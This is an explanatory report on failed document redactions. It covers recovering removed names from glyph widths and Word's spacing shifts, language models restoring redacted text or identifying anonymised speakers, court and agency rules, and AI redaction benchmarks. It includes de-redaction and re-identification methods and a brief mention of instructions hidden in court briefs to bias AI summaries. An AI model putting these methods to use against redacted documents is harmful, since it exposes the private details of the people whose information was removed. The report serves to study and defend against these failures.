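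When a lawyer redacts a settlement letter for delivery as page images with separate text files, the software burns a black box into the image, leaving no text under it. But if the software made the text file from the unredacted letter, that file still contains the settlement line. The redaction looks sound on screen, but a search for "settlement" finds the amount, and an AI review tool that works from the text files also receives it.

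The usual remedy is to discard the original text of any redacted document and make a new text file by running OCR on the redacted image. Parties often write this into their agreement on how to exchange documents. The redacted words can still remain in the text file if somebody adds a redaction after the software has made the text files and updates only the image. The load file also needs checking, since the email subject line it records may contain the amount that the lawyer blacked out in the message.

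A tool that looks for text under rectangles would miss this fault, because the image passes inspection and the text file contains no boxes to check. The fault appears only when someone compares the image with the text file.

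## What can be worked out after the text has been removed?

Suppose the sender has deleted the settlement line from the letter and from every separate text file. No extractor can return it, but the black bar still shows how much space the words took up, and the rest of the letter gives clues to what they were.

### Counting characters

In a fixed-width typeface such as Courier, every character takes up the same space. A Courier character at 12 points is 7.2 points wide (a point is 1/72 of an inch), so a gap of 172.8 points held 24 characters. If a reader guesses that the removed text began with "Settlement: " and ended with " euros", those words and spaces account for 18 characters. The remaining six fit a five-digit amount with a comma, from 10,000 to 99,999 euros.

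That still leaves 90,000 possible amounts. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) measured clues like this in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so a clue worth *b* bits cuts *N* candidates to about *N*/2^*b*. The number of letters in a surname was worth 2.9 bits on average, which would reduce their list of 151,671 American surnames to roughly 20,000.

### Adding up letter widths

Most documents use proportional typefaces, in which an "m" is wider than an "i". The width of a word then depends on which letters it contains:

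```
width = font size × (w1 + w2 + ... + wn) / 2048
```

Here w1 to wn are the letter widths listed in the font file. In Times New Roman, they are in units of 1/2048 of the font size.

Suppose the letter also named a witness, and the sender deleted the name, leaving a gap 33.3 points wide in 12-point Times New Roman. Three invented names can be tested against it:

| Name | Letter widths | Sum | Width at 12 points |
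|---|---|---|---|
| Harper | 1479 + 909 + 683 + 1024 + 909 + 683 | 5687 | 33.3 points |
| Archer | 1479 + 683 + 909 + 1024 + 909 + 683 | 5687 | 33.3 points |
| Miller | 1821 + 569 + 569 + 569 + 909 + 683 | 5120 | 30.0 points |

The name Miller is more than a millimetre too short for the gap. Harper and Archer are exactly the same width, so the gap can't be used to tell them apart. In Courier, all three names would have fitted because each has six letters.

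The method helps little with removed numbers, because nearly all fonts give the ten digits the same width. The settlement amount, for example, is no easier to work out in Times New Roman than in Courier.

### The shifts that Word leaves

A PDF can also move single letters by tiny amounts. The instruction `[(Exh)-2(ibit A.)] TJ` draws "Exhibit A." with a little extra space between the "h" and the "i". The -2 is in thousandths of the font size, so at 12 points the shift is less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

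Bland, Iyer and Levchenko worked out how Microsoft Word chooses these shifts. Word lays out text with its own internal letter widths, which differ slightly from those in the font. When it saves a PDF, it goes along each line from left to right and adds up the differences. Once the total passes three units, Word writes a shift to correct it and starts the tally again. Each shift therefore depends on the letters before it. Many redaction tools delete the letters of a name but leave the shifts further along the line. Harper and Archer have the same total width, but their wide and narrow letters come in a different order, so the two names may produce different shifts.

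The researchers' software lays out the line with each name on a list and rejects any name that would not reproduce the surviving positions exactly. A laptop can test 80,000 names a second. To measure how much this reveals, they placed words from their lists in text from the New York Times, redacted them, and counted how many other entries would have left the same traces. These are the results for surnames in 10-point type:

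| Typeface and software | Bits revealed | Chance of a right guess if all surnames are equally likely | Chance if the guesser picks the most common surname that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2.9 | Under 1% | Not reported |
| Times New Roman, Google Docs | 8.2 | Under 1% | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 12.4 | 11% | 59% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 14.8 | 33% | 81% |

Google Docs adds no shifts, so its row shows what the width alone gives away.

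The study's best-known figure is for an initial with a surname. The clues in a typical Word document cut the roughly 3.9 million possible combinations (26 initials times 151,671 surnames) to about 200, a reduction of log2(3,900,000 / 200), or about 14.3 bits. In the 2022 version of the paper, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko put the remainder at about 500, a reduction of 12.9 bits. The detailed results are the same in both versions and suggest that the typeface matters more than either headline number. The clues provide 13.1 bits in Times New Roman, leaving around 440 names, and 15.4 bits in Calibri, leaving around 90.

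### Real documents and real tools

The attack worked less well on real documents than in the simulation. The researchers tried it on 769 redacted names in freedom of information releases and inspector general reports. For 421 of them, no name on the list fitted. Among the rest, the median number of candidates was 494 in the freedom of information releases and 1,081 in the inspector general reports, and only three redactions matched just one name.

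Some of those candidate lists probably did not include the true name. Based on how names appear in court papers, the researchers expected about 72% of the redacted names to be in a form their list did not cover, but only 55% produced no match. They attributed the difference, about 17% of all cases, to false matches. If that is right, more than a third of the lists the software returned lacked the true name.

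They also tested the attack on a few court documents where they knew the redacted names, because the text could still be copied from under the box. They deleted the names properly before running the attack. The true name was always among the remaining candidates if the starting list contained it. In two cases where the name was the only redaction on its line, 24 and 210 candidates remained, and the true names ranked 14th and 127th by how common they were, so picking the most common name would have identified the wrong person both times.

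How much a document reveals also depends on the redaction tool. Two of the 11 tools in the study, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, left the whole text in place, though PDFzorro did so only if the user did not also lock the file. Their makers have since fixed both. PDFelement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit and Nitro removed the text but kept the exact gap and the shifts. OpenText Brava and iText's pdfSweep kept the width. Brava also replaced each deleted character with a space, so anyone could count the characters. Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com and Adobe Acrobat turned pages into images, which left only an approximate width. Adobe told the researchers that Acrobat does not work this way, but in their tests it did, unless the user postponed saving.

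### Defences

The NSA's method is to replace the secret in the original Word file with Xs or the word "REDACTED" before making the PDF. Word then calculates every position from the replacement. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko say this is probably the only perfectly secure option.

Someone who has only the PDF can redact the whole line or several neighbouring words, so an attacker has to guess more text. Software can also round or delete the small shifts. The 2022 version also recommended rounding the gap to a fixed width. The final recommendations omit this advice, though the researchers' free repair tool can still do it.

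Turning the page into an image removes some, but not all, of the information that the width of a gap gives about the missing name. In a test with ten lines from court documents, a list of 235,560 names produced an average of 2,017 different gap widths. After conversion at 300 dots per inch, 252 could still be told apart, which reduced the information from about 11 bits to 8. At 600 dots per inch, 377 could be told apart. The researchers consider the figures for images a lower bound, because the grey pixels at the edges of letters may reveal their positions more precisely.

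All of these methods change more of the document than the secret itself, and a court or agency may not allow that.

Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged that the attack was possible, but as of 2023 the researchers knew of no change by either company that would do much to prevent it. The researchers tested a 2021 edition of Acrobat and versions of Word up to 2021. Newer software may or may not have the same weakness, so a cautious user would test it.

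### Restoring words from context

Position clues need a list of candidates. A language model can propose words without one, by reading the text around the gap.

Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, gave redacted documents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to restore the missing text. The model restored less than 10% of the redacted words or word pieces exactly, not counting punctuation and very common words.

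This is weak evidence that redacted text is safe from today's models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. An average below 0.1 could also mean that the model recovered all the redacted text in a few documents and none in the others. The scoring is also strict. An answer of "forty thousand" would count as a failure where the original had "40,000", even though it reveals the same information.

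*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) shows that how much removed text a model can restore depends on what else it can read. Charpentier and Lison masked names, places, dates and similar details in 298 Wikipedia biographies and had a small model fill them in. With no other documents to consult, the model restored 6% of the details exactly. With Wikipedia's non-biographical articles, it restored about 8%, and with the other biographies as well, about 10%. When the original version of the masked biography was also available, it restored 80%.

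Newer tests with stronger models mostly measure whether a model can identify the person a text is about, rather than recover the missing words. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) made 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, removed the names and other direct identifiers, and told models to identify the speaker. With web search, the five best set-ups were right about 48% of the time.

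Wen and Li then took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker and ran standard software to mask any remaining names of people, places and organizations. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, still identified 85.3% of the speakers, down from 97.2%. The masking had changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in descriptions of jobs, projects and dates that revealed who the speakers were. Removing those passages as well required editing 2.64% of the text and lowered the average identification rate across all models from 75.1% to 35.1%.

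*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI agents could identify people from limited data. In the version of a well-known Netflix test that gave attackers the least data, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. But *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study that found little risk of language models re-identifying people in well-anonymized Swiss court rulings. The findings are compatible, because careful anonymization removes much more than names. The Swiss study is also older than the models that Wen and Li used.

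Removing enough context can make a text useless. In *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, Gusain and Leith (2025) tried to redact sensitive sentences, such as those about medical conditions, until they could no longer be told apart statistically from harmless ones. An earlier method had to delete almost 80% of the words. They chose the words to delete more carefully and needed to remove 20–30%, though the resulting privacy is estimated, not guaranteed.

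### Recovery or guess?

If a model correctly fills the gap in the letter with "40,000 euros", the answer alone doesn't show how it got the amount. It may have worked it out from the later sentence about half the settlement, guessed a typical figure and been lucky, or seen the letter in training.

To find out how a model arrives at the redacted amount, a tester could make a hundred copies of the letter, each with a different random amount and a matching half payment, and redact the amount in all of them. A model that keeps answering "40,000 euros" is guessing. If its answers change with the amounts, something left in the letter reveals them. The model cannot have memorized the amounts, because they did not exist when it was trained.

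A tester can check whether a model is relying on its memory of a published document by replacing the names in it. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a model swapped real case names and citations for invented ones and left the facts and structure unchanged. Performance should have dropped if it had depended on remembering famous cases. Charpentier and Lison did not have this safeguard, and they warn that their model may have seen the Wikipedia pages and court rulings in training, which would inflate its scores.

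Researchers often ask a model to complete someone's email address and treat success as proof of memory, but the prompt may already contain most of the answer. If a letter still shows the address j.harper@example.com, a model can restore the removed name "Harper" without having memorized it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer had in common, as a fraction of the answer. For email addresses that their largest model completed correctly, the average overlap was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they counted only cases with little overlap, success fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages they tested.

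Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger ones clearly remember facts about people with a public profile. With web search switched off, three of the models in Wen and Li's study still identified 15–28% of the speakers. Wen and Li also used the search records to separate memory from research. In some interviews, Kimi K3 had included the right name in a search query before, or at the same time as, the name first appeared in a result. When these interviews were rerun without search, the model was still right 81% of the time, compared with 25% for interviews where the name had first appeared in a search result.

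The person whose name is revealed may not care how the model got it, but the sender needs to know. The sender can delete an email address that reveals the name, but not what the model learned in training.

### Two versions of one document

If two releases of a document have different redactions, a reader can fill the gaps without any guessing.

Text removed from one version of a document may still be readable in another. Libroot found an example among the Snowden documents. In January 2015, Der Spiegel published a properly redacted file of an internal NSA interview, with one passage blacked out. Six months later, a journalist from the German broadcaster NDR showed the same interview in a conference talk, with different redactions that left the passage readable. Libroot noticed the difference more than a decade later in a video of the talk, but does not call it a clear failure, since the two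 newsrooms may have disagreed about what needed to be secret.

The risk that a redacted name can be recovered grows with the number of copies, as the inconsistently redacted duplicates in the Epstein files showed. If reviewers redact a name correctly 95% of the time and treat ten copies independently, the chance that the name stays visible in at least one copy is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Software can find the other version too. The jump from 10% to 80% in Charpentier and Lison's test came from adding the original to the database. A search engine may be able to find the original from just an unusual phrase near the gap. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) proposes having a language model reword such phrases slightly so that searches no longer match them. That could work for a research dataset, but hardly for a contract or a court exhibit, where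 the exact wording matters.

### How short must the list be?

Position clues can only rule out names. If the true name is not on the attacker's list, the attack finds nothing or lists the wrong people. It may therefore seem to threaten only secrets that were nearly known already.

A removed name is easier to work out when the reader has a short list of candidates. The clues that Word leaves in Times New Roman give 12.4 bits of information, so about one surname in 5,400 fits. That would leave about 28 of all American surnames, but if the witness in the letter is known to work at a company with 500 employees, the true name would usually be the only match on the staff list. Even if the sender had turned the page into an image, leaving about 8 bits, only two other employees would fit on average. If the witness is known to be one of 12 people, the number of letters alone would normally narrow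 the list to two or three names.

If a removed name comes from a short public list, such as the countries of the world or the members of a parliament, a reader can check which names fit the gap. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko found that the width of the gap in Times New Roman was enough to pick the right country name 77% of the time from a list of 566. In 2004, Claire Whelan and David Naccache used widths to work out a country name in a memo about the Iraq war.

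The objection is much stronger for other kinds of text. In a sample of 100 redactions, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko counted 52 personal names, 26 phrases too long to attack and 17 numbers. The settlement amount is a number, and only knowledge of the dispute would narrow it down. For example, someone who knew that the parties had agreed on a multiple of 5,000 euros would have 18 possible amounts to consider instead of 90,000.

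Language models may extend the attack to longer passages by suggesting phrases for the position test to check. The researchers expected this in 2023 but did not try it. Models with web search can draw up the list of candidates themselves. In Wen and Li's study, models identified the right person 91.2% of the time when that person appeared in their search results. But even the best model found that person for only about half the interviews, and everyone in the study had put personal details online, so a witness with no public profile would be harder to find. Such a search can also harm someone else. When a model had the right person in its results and still answered wrongly, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time.

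## What do courts and agencies require, and what follows when a redaction fails?

Most legal rules require far less than it would take to defeat this kind of search. US federal courts list the personal details that a public filing must leave out, but do not explain how to remove them from a file. If the text stays in the file, the consequences depend largely on who received the document and what that person did with it.

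### What US filings must leave out

In the E-Government Act of 2002, Congress told the federal courts to protect privacy in documents filed electronically. The resulting rules took effect on 1 December 2007. Civil Rule 5.2, whose text appears in EDRM's *Rule 5.2*, covers four kinds of detail. A filing may include only:

- the last four digits of a social security or taxpayer identification number
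- the year of a person's birth
- a child's initials
- the last four digits of a financial account number

The criminal counterpart, given in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 49.1. Privacy Protection For Filings Made with the Court*, has the same list and adds home addresses. A filing may give only the city and state of a home address.

If someone attached the settlement letter to a court filing, neither rule would require them to redact the 40,000 euros. A judge can order further redactions for good cause, or let a party file a document under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. Most of the redaction failures Timothy Lee counted in PACER involved trade secrets, which the privacy rules don't mention.

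Neither rule defines redaction. Read literally, the current rule is violated when a filing covers a social security number with a black rectangle but still includes all nine digits underneath. People waive the rule's protection for their own details if they file them "without redaction and not under seal", but the rule does not specify whether a failed redaction counts as no redaction.

Under the rules, a filer can avoid this problem by replacing each detail with a label, such as "Account A", and giving the court a sealed list that matches the labels to the details. If the filer makes the replacement before creating the PDF, the public file never contains the account number.

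The filer is responsible for redaction. The committee that drafted Rule 5.2 noted in 2007 that court clerks do not have to check filings for compliance. A local rule of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri puts the responsibility "solely with the filing party".

Court websites give little advice on how to redact, and some of it is ambiguous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California tells filers to omit or remove personal details, but adds that details already in a document should be "blacked out" or redacted. A filer could follow that advice by drawing a black rectangle over text that remains in the file. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Important Privacy Notice* shows the format xxx-xx-1234, and a filer who types over a Social Security number this way deletes its first five digits.

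Court filing rules can also make a safe redaction method harder to use. The Volokh Conspiracy calls printing a document, blacking it out and scanning it the most reliable kind of redaction, but notes that many courts require searchable PDFs made directly on a computer. Replacing the confidential text in the word processor before making the PDF meets this requirement and still removes it.

When a lawyer files a document, the courts' electronic system displays the question "have you redacted?", according to the *Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026) from the Judicial Conference of the United States, the federal courts' policy-making body. A lawyer who has drawn black boxes over the text would sincerely answer yes. One of the conference's committees has urged court administrators to add features to the next system that help filers check their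 documents automatically. If such a check reads the text layer, it could find social security numbers under black boxes as well as uncovered ones.

### Stricter rules, same gap

No change to either rule took effect in 2025 or 2026, but both may become stricter. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, would require filers in civil and criminal cases to leave out social security and taxpayer numbers entirely. The drafting committee concluded that even the last four digits are useful to identity thieves. Filers would also have to use pseudonyms instead of initials for children. The committee prefers gender-neutral pseudonyms because knowing a child's sex, along with other facts in a filing, can make the child easier to identify.

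The draft also makes clear that the rules cover exhibits and attachments. This responds to research by the Federal Judicial Center, which found that about half of the documents with unredacted social security numbers were financial papers such as tax records, bank statements and payroll records. Lawyers usually attach such papers rather than write them, so they have to find the numbers in somebody else's document.

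The public can comment until 15 February 2027, and the changes cannot take effect before 1 December 2028. The changes would do little about failed redactions. Filers would have to "omit or completely redact" the numbers, but "completely" refers to how many digits filers remove. Neither the proposed wording of the two rules nor the committee's notes on them mention text that remains under a box.

The courts' priorities make some sense, because filers seem to forget a redaction more often than they do one incorrectly. The Federal Judicial Center's 2024 study found unredacted social security numbers in about one in 1,000 sampled documents. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko found copyable text under boxes in about one in 14,000. The comparison is rough, since 22% of the numbers in the 2024 study appeared to be exempt from the rule and another 6% belonged to people who had waived its protection. If the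 study's software searched extracted text, it may also have counted some numbers that were under black boxes.

Unredacted home addresses are a bigger problem. The center found them in 2.7% of a sample of 10,000 documents from criminal cases in the district courts, and 63% of those addresses appeared to break the rules.

### What agencies tell their staff

American agencies have clearer legal instructions than lawyers do. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that withholds part of a record must release the rest after "deletion" of the exempt portions, and must normally mark how much it deleted and which exemption it relied on. A black rectangle over text that is still in the file meets the marking requirement without deleting anything. The cited exemption can also help a reader guess what is missing, because one exemption covers personal privacy and another covers trade secrets.

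The practical guidance from security agencies and regulators varies mainly in the kind of file it covers.

| Guidance | Main instruction | Hidden data it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency, instructions for Word files (2005) | Delete or replace the secret in a copy of the Word file, then make the PDF | Text under boxes or black highlighting, covered or shrunken pictures, document properties |
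| US National Security Agency, guide to Acrobat X | Apply redactions to a copy, then sanitize it | Metadata, attachments, scripts, layers, bookmarks, form entries, comments, data from earlier saves |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre (2018) | Before redacting in Acrobat, check which program made the PDF | Text left anywhere in the file's structure, including clues in font data |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office, notice on spreadsheets (2023) | Stop publishing original spreadsheets in answer to information requests, and convert them to a simple format such as CSV | Hidden sheets and other data behind the visible cells |

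The NSA's instructions for Word files are the oldest in the table, but they also prevent a kind of attack demonstrated much later. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko showed that the positions of the remaining letters can reveal a deleted name.

The NSA and Australian documents all predate ChatGPT and do not cover language models. But the Australian testers' strict standard, that the data must be gone from the whole file, suits automated readers best.

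The British regulator issued its notice after the Police Service of Northern Ireland released the spreadsheet with the hidden staff list. A CSV file contains one sheet of plain values, so it cannot include a hidden second sheet or a pivot table's cache. Excel does copy the contents of hidden rows and columns into a CSV file, but anyone who opens the file can see them, so the sender has a chance to notice them.

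The regulator fined the police service £750,000 in October 2024. It did not fine the Ministry of Defence for leaking the spreadsheet of Afghan applicants, although this led to a secret resettlement programme and a court order that kept the press from reporting the leak for almost two years. The same data protection duties apply when an organization fails to remove personal details it meant to redact, though neither of these cases involved a black box placed over text.

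### Yeates v Swire Shipping

A failed redaction ended a lawsuit in Australia. Timothy Yeates, who represented himself, was suing his former employer, Swire Shipping, in the Federal Circuit and Family Court. The company had given him documents with redactions over material covered by legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A court registrar had upheld the privilege weeks before the hearing, according to Neilson (2026), in *LPP breach forces judge into ‘difficult position’*.

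Yeates could read text under the redactions. Gardner (2026) recounts in *Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI* that Yeates asked the registrar for unredacted copies of all the documents and remarked that the redactions "do not appear to have been done particularly well". The hearing, scheduled for four days, collapsed on the first day when it became clear that Yeates could read two privileged emails. Judge Douglas Humphreys learned that the material related to settlement negotiations and one witness's state of mind.

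The company's lawyers asked for a permanent stay, which ends a claim without deciding who was right. They argued that the company could no longer have a fair trial because Yeates had read the privileged text. Judge Humphreys granted the stay on 24 August 2026 ([2026] FedCFamC2G 1643).

If Yeates had had a lawyer, the judge would ordinarily have ordered the documents returned and required Yeates to hire a new lawyer, who could have continued the case without knowing what the emails contained. But Yeates was representing himself, so he could not be replaced and could not forget what he had read. Neilson reports that Judge Humphreys saw only two options, to grant the stay or refuse it.

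Yeates also refused to give sworn evidence about which privileged material he had seen, so the judge could not be satisfied that he had read only the two emails. The judge found "egregious fault on both sides", but Yeates lost his claim even though the company's side had produced the faulty documents. If other courts followed this approach without looking at the recipient's conduct, a party could benefit from its own bad redaction. The case is a weak precedent for going that far because Yeates refused to give evidence.

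### Does converting to PDF help?

Judge Humphreys called it "legal practice '101'" to convert documents to PDF before sending them, so that nobody can get at earlier amendments by editing the document. This is sound advice for some Word files. If the author hides the markup before exporting the document, the PDF normally leaves out tracked deletions, and the recipient does not get the Word file that contains them.

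But conversion does not remove text under black highlighting or a drawn box, as the earlier failures with Google Docs and Word showed. A sender who drew a box over the settlement line in Word and then followed the judge's advice would still disclose the amount.

The advice might not have helped in this case. Neilson reports that an Adobe application revealed the redacted text, which suggests that the documents were already PDFs. The judge's broader point, that the material was "capable of being accessed" whether or not anyone had meant to disclose it, is easier to defend. A sender can test whether redacted text is accessible before sending the file.

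### Failures in public

Yeates was a single recipient whom a court could question, but a failed redaction can also expose text to the public. On 8 January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, filed a badly redacted document on a public court docket. They were responding to prosecutors' accusations that Manafort had lied to investigators after agreeing to cooperate. Reporters copied the text from under the black bars and published it the same day. The lawyers filed a corrected version, but the text was already public.

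In April 2025, Meta's lawyers made a similar mistake with slides they used at the start of an antitrust trial brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. The badly redacted slides exposed confidential business information belonging to other companies, including Apple and Snap, whose lawyers complained in court. Apple had to rely on a rival's lawyers to redact its information, and it was harmed when they failed.

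In *Black Boxes and Bad Habits*, a post about Meta's mistake, Sparks writes that in three decades of legal work, people who sent him redacted PDFs had usually just drawn a black square over the text. That is a much higher failure rate than the 9.7% Lee found among PACER documents with redaction boxes. Colleagues may take less care with files they send to each other than with public filings, and Sparks may also remember the bad ones more readily.

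### When privileged text gets out by mistake

In US federal cases, privileged text exposed by a failed redaction stays privileged under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder of the privilege had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

When a redaction fails, the dispute is likely to be about whether the sender took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. The black bar is good evidence that the sender did not mean to disclose the text, but the NSA warned about black boxes in 2005, and a sender can test one in a few seconds by trying to copy the covered text. A sender who used a proper redaction tool that failed because of a bug has a better case than one who used a drawing tool and never tested the result. The parties can avoid much of this dispute by asking the court for an order under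 Rule 502(d), which can provide in advance that disclosures in the case do not waive privilege in that case or any other.

When a party claims privilege over information it produced in discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) requires the recipient to return, sequester or destroy the information and any copies. The recipient must not use the information until the privilege dispute is resolved, and must take reasonable steps to get it back if they have already shared it.

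Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who knows or reasonably should know that a document or electronic information arrived by mistake must promptly notify the sender, even if no one has complained. Most states have adopted the rule in some form. The model rule does not itself require the lawyer to stop reading, although some states go further.

Australian solicitors face stricter professional rules. A solicitor who realizes that confidential material arrived by mistake must stop reading it, notify the other side and not use it. These rules did not bind Yeates, because he was not a solicitor. In *Expense Reduction Analysts v Armstrong* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that judges can order the return of documents mistakenly disclosed in discovery without a long dispute over waiver.

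These protections might not cover the settlement line. If one side sent the letter to the other during negotiations, the amount may be confidential, but the letter is not a private communication between a lawyer and a client. The companies exposed by Meta's slides had a similar problem, and their remedy would come from a confidentiality agreement or a court's protective order, either of which may have different terms on mistakes.

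### When software reads first

All these rules were developed for a person who opens a document and notices something wrong. Suppose a lawyer uploads the settlement letter with 300 other documents and asks an AI tool for a timeline. The tool extracts the covered line and includes "40,000 euros" in its answer. The lawyer has not opened the letter and does not know that a black bar covers that line.

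No court appears to have decided whether the lawyer has "read" the covered text at that point, or when the duty to notify begins. The model rule's test is what a lawyer reasonably should know, which could support either answer. The lawyer can argue that nothing in the timeline suggested a mistake. The sender can reply that the lawyer chose the tool, had the original page and would have seen the bar by checking the source of the figure. That reply becomes stronger as more lawyers learn how these tools read PDFs, and if the lawyer relied on the figure in a court document, since careful lawyers check their sources before filing.

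American bar associations disagree about whether lawyers may deliberately search for hidden data in files they receive. A 2006 American Bar Association opinion concluded that the model rules do not generally prohibit lawyers from examining metadata in those files, but some state bar associations have taken the opposite view. A ban on deliberate searching might not cover an AI document system, which extracts hidden text from every file without anyone deciding to look for it.

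The duty to deal with "any copies" after notice is hard to carry out. A lawyer who deletes only the PDF has probably not complied, because the amount may remain in a retrieval index or a summary.

The AI tool's records could settle the kind of question that Judge Humphreys was unable to answer. If the tool saves its prompts, they show which covered passages it received. But if someone in Yeates's position had uploaded every document to a chatbot that read the text layers, the records might show that the tool received all the hidden text, including passages he never read himself. A judge would then have to decide whether the tool's access is enough to make a trial unfair. No court appears to have ruled on that either.

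A court's own software might also read text hidden in a filing. In the blog post *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a judge asks whether such software may sometimes "ingest one document while the judge reads another". The judge's main worry is that a litigant could hide instructions that bias an AI summary of a brief. The judge presents this as a thought exercise and acknowledges that court tools may already remove hidden text. A failed redaction could have a related effect by accident. If an AI summary included a settlement offer that had been covered but not removed, the offer might influence the judge, and the parties would not know that they needed to object.

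### Limits on putting case documents into AI tools

Some courts have begun to control which AI tools may receive case documents. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, issued on 16 April 2026, applies to everyone who appears before the court or files documents there, including witnesses and people without lawyers. It does not apply to the separate court that heard Yeates's claim.

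The practice note warns that other people may gain access to information entered into a generally available AI tool. Before entering anything, users must consider whether it is privileged, confidential, subject to a court order, or received only for use in the current case. They must not enter information in breach of those restrictions, and doing so can lead to costs orders or professional consequences, "even if sharing that information was not intended".

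The recipient of the settlement letter sees a black bar where the redaction failed and may reasonably conclude that the secret is gone, but uploading the letter would still put the secret into the tool. The practice note does not mention hidden text, so it is unclear how the court would treat a user who had checked every visible word. It seems fair to argue that the sender caused the breach, but the wording on unintended sharing gives the user a reason to check the text layer first.

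The court is somewhat less concerned about "closed" tools, which operate in a controlled environment, but using their output for a different purpose can still breach the duty to use documents only for the case in which they were obtained. The court concedes that such limits may be hard to track, and adds that this may influence whether a party uses an AI tool at all.

An American judge went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, in which residents near a chemical facility in Kansas City are suing over illnesses they attribute to toxic emissions. A protective order already limited the parties to secure AI tools for confidential material. On 25 March 2026, Judge Angel Mitchell extended that limit to all discovery material (Smith, 2026, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*). Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells the kind of AI tools the order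 permits.

The order distinguishes "open-loop" tools, which use uploaded material to train their models, from "closed-loop" tools, whose providers agree by contract not to. The judge was mainly concerned that once privileged information has been used to train a model, it is practically impossible to take back or delete when the case ends. Two of the defendants must also comply with European data protection law.

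The residents objected that the order would raise their costs and restrict their right to publish documents that were not confidential. Judge Mitchell answered that the rule applied equally to both sides and that the residents could still use closed tools. They could also publish non-confidential documents on a website or in a court filing. An AI company might then collect a document from a public website and train a model on it, which is an odd gap. The order makes more sense as a way to protect material that nobody has yet realized is sensitive.

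Failed redactions are a good example of such material. Under the earlier order, a document that the parties had not marked confidential could go into any AI tool, including any text left under its black bars. The wider ban applies whether or not anyone has noticed the sensitive text. But it covers only *Jeffries*, and other judges may consider it excessive for less sensitive documents.

Five days later, a federal judge in Colorado ruled in *Morgan v. V2X*. The plaintiff, who represented himself, wanted to use AI tools on V2X's documents, and the company feared that its trade secrets and personnel files were going into ordinary chatbots. According to Smith, the judge held that the name of an AI tool is not protected work product (material a party prepares for a lawsuit). If uploading confidential material may compromise it, the other side is entitled to know where the material went. A sender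 who discovers a failed redaction also needs to know where the copies went in order to ask for them back.

Neither American decision prevents the recipient's own software from reading covered text. A closed tool may keep the settlement letter away from the public and out of a model's training data, but if it reads the text layer, it will still show the opposing lawyer the 40,000 euro figure.

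## Can AI systems do the redacting?

An AI tool that reads a whole file can expose text that the sender of a letter failed to redact properly, but it can also help the sender redact the letter. A company could have a language model look for settlement amounts in thousands of letters before anyone outside the company sees them. Some American agencies already do something similar with public records.

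### Finding, deciding and deleting

Redaction involves finding passages that might be sensitive, deciding which must be removed, and deleting those from the file. A language model can do the first two steps from the text alone, but other software usually does the deleting.

Suppose a company asks a model to remove the terms of the settlement from the letter. The model returns "Settlement: 40,000 euros" and the later sentence about half the settlement, which a tired person might overlook. A program then finds those passages on the page and redacts them. If the program only draws black rectangles over them, as the manual for PDF Oxide describes, the figure is still in the file even though the model identified the right passages.

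The program may also delete too little. In a scan, it might blacken the image but leave the OCR text in the file. If the company gave the model only the text of the page, the model could not have flagged an amount in the file's title or bookmarks. An AI agent that can run code could do the deleting itself, but it would probably use the same PDF libraries and could make the same mistakes.

### Masking or rewriting

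*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well eleven language models find and remove sensitive information in text. Each model received a text and a security policy, such as a rule that instructors' names must stay confidential, and returned a redacted version. The test used 187 policies and 514 texts, which were student essays, emails from the energy company Enron, and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state.

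They scored facts instead of words. Two annotators, working from a model's first draft, broke the texts into 8,053 short statements, including some that a reader could only infer. After each redaction, GPT-4.1-mini judged which statements a reader could still work out. The security score is the share of sensitive statements that a reader could no longer work out, and the utility score is the share of harmless statements that a reader still could. A model that deleted only the settlement line from the letter would get no credit for hiding the total, because a reader could work it out from the sentence about the half payment.

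The researchers compared two approaches. In masking, the model picks out sensitive words and phrases to remove, much as a person would with black bars. In adversarial redaction, the model rewrites the text to remove the information, and can then do the same to its own output.

| Method | Sensitive facts removed, all models | Harmless facts kept, all models | GPT-5-mini: removed | GPT-5-mini: kept |
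|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 36–52% | 73–85% | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| One rewrite | 47–72% | 49–75% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Two rewrites | 57–81% | 38–65% | 80.9% | 37.6% |

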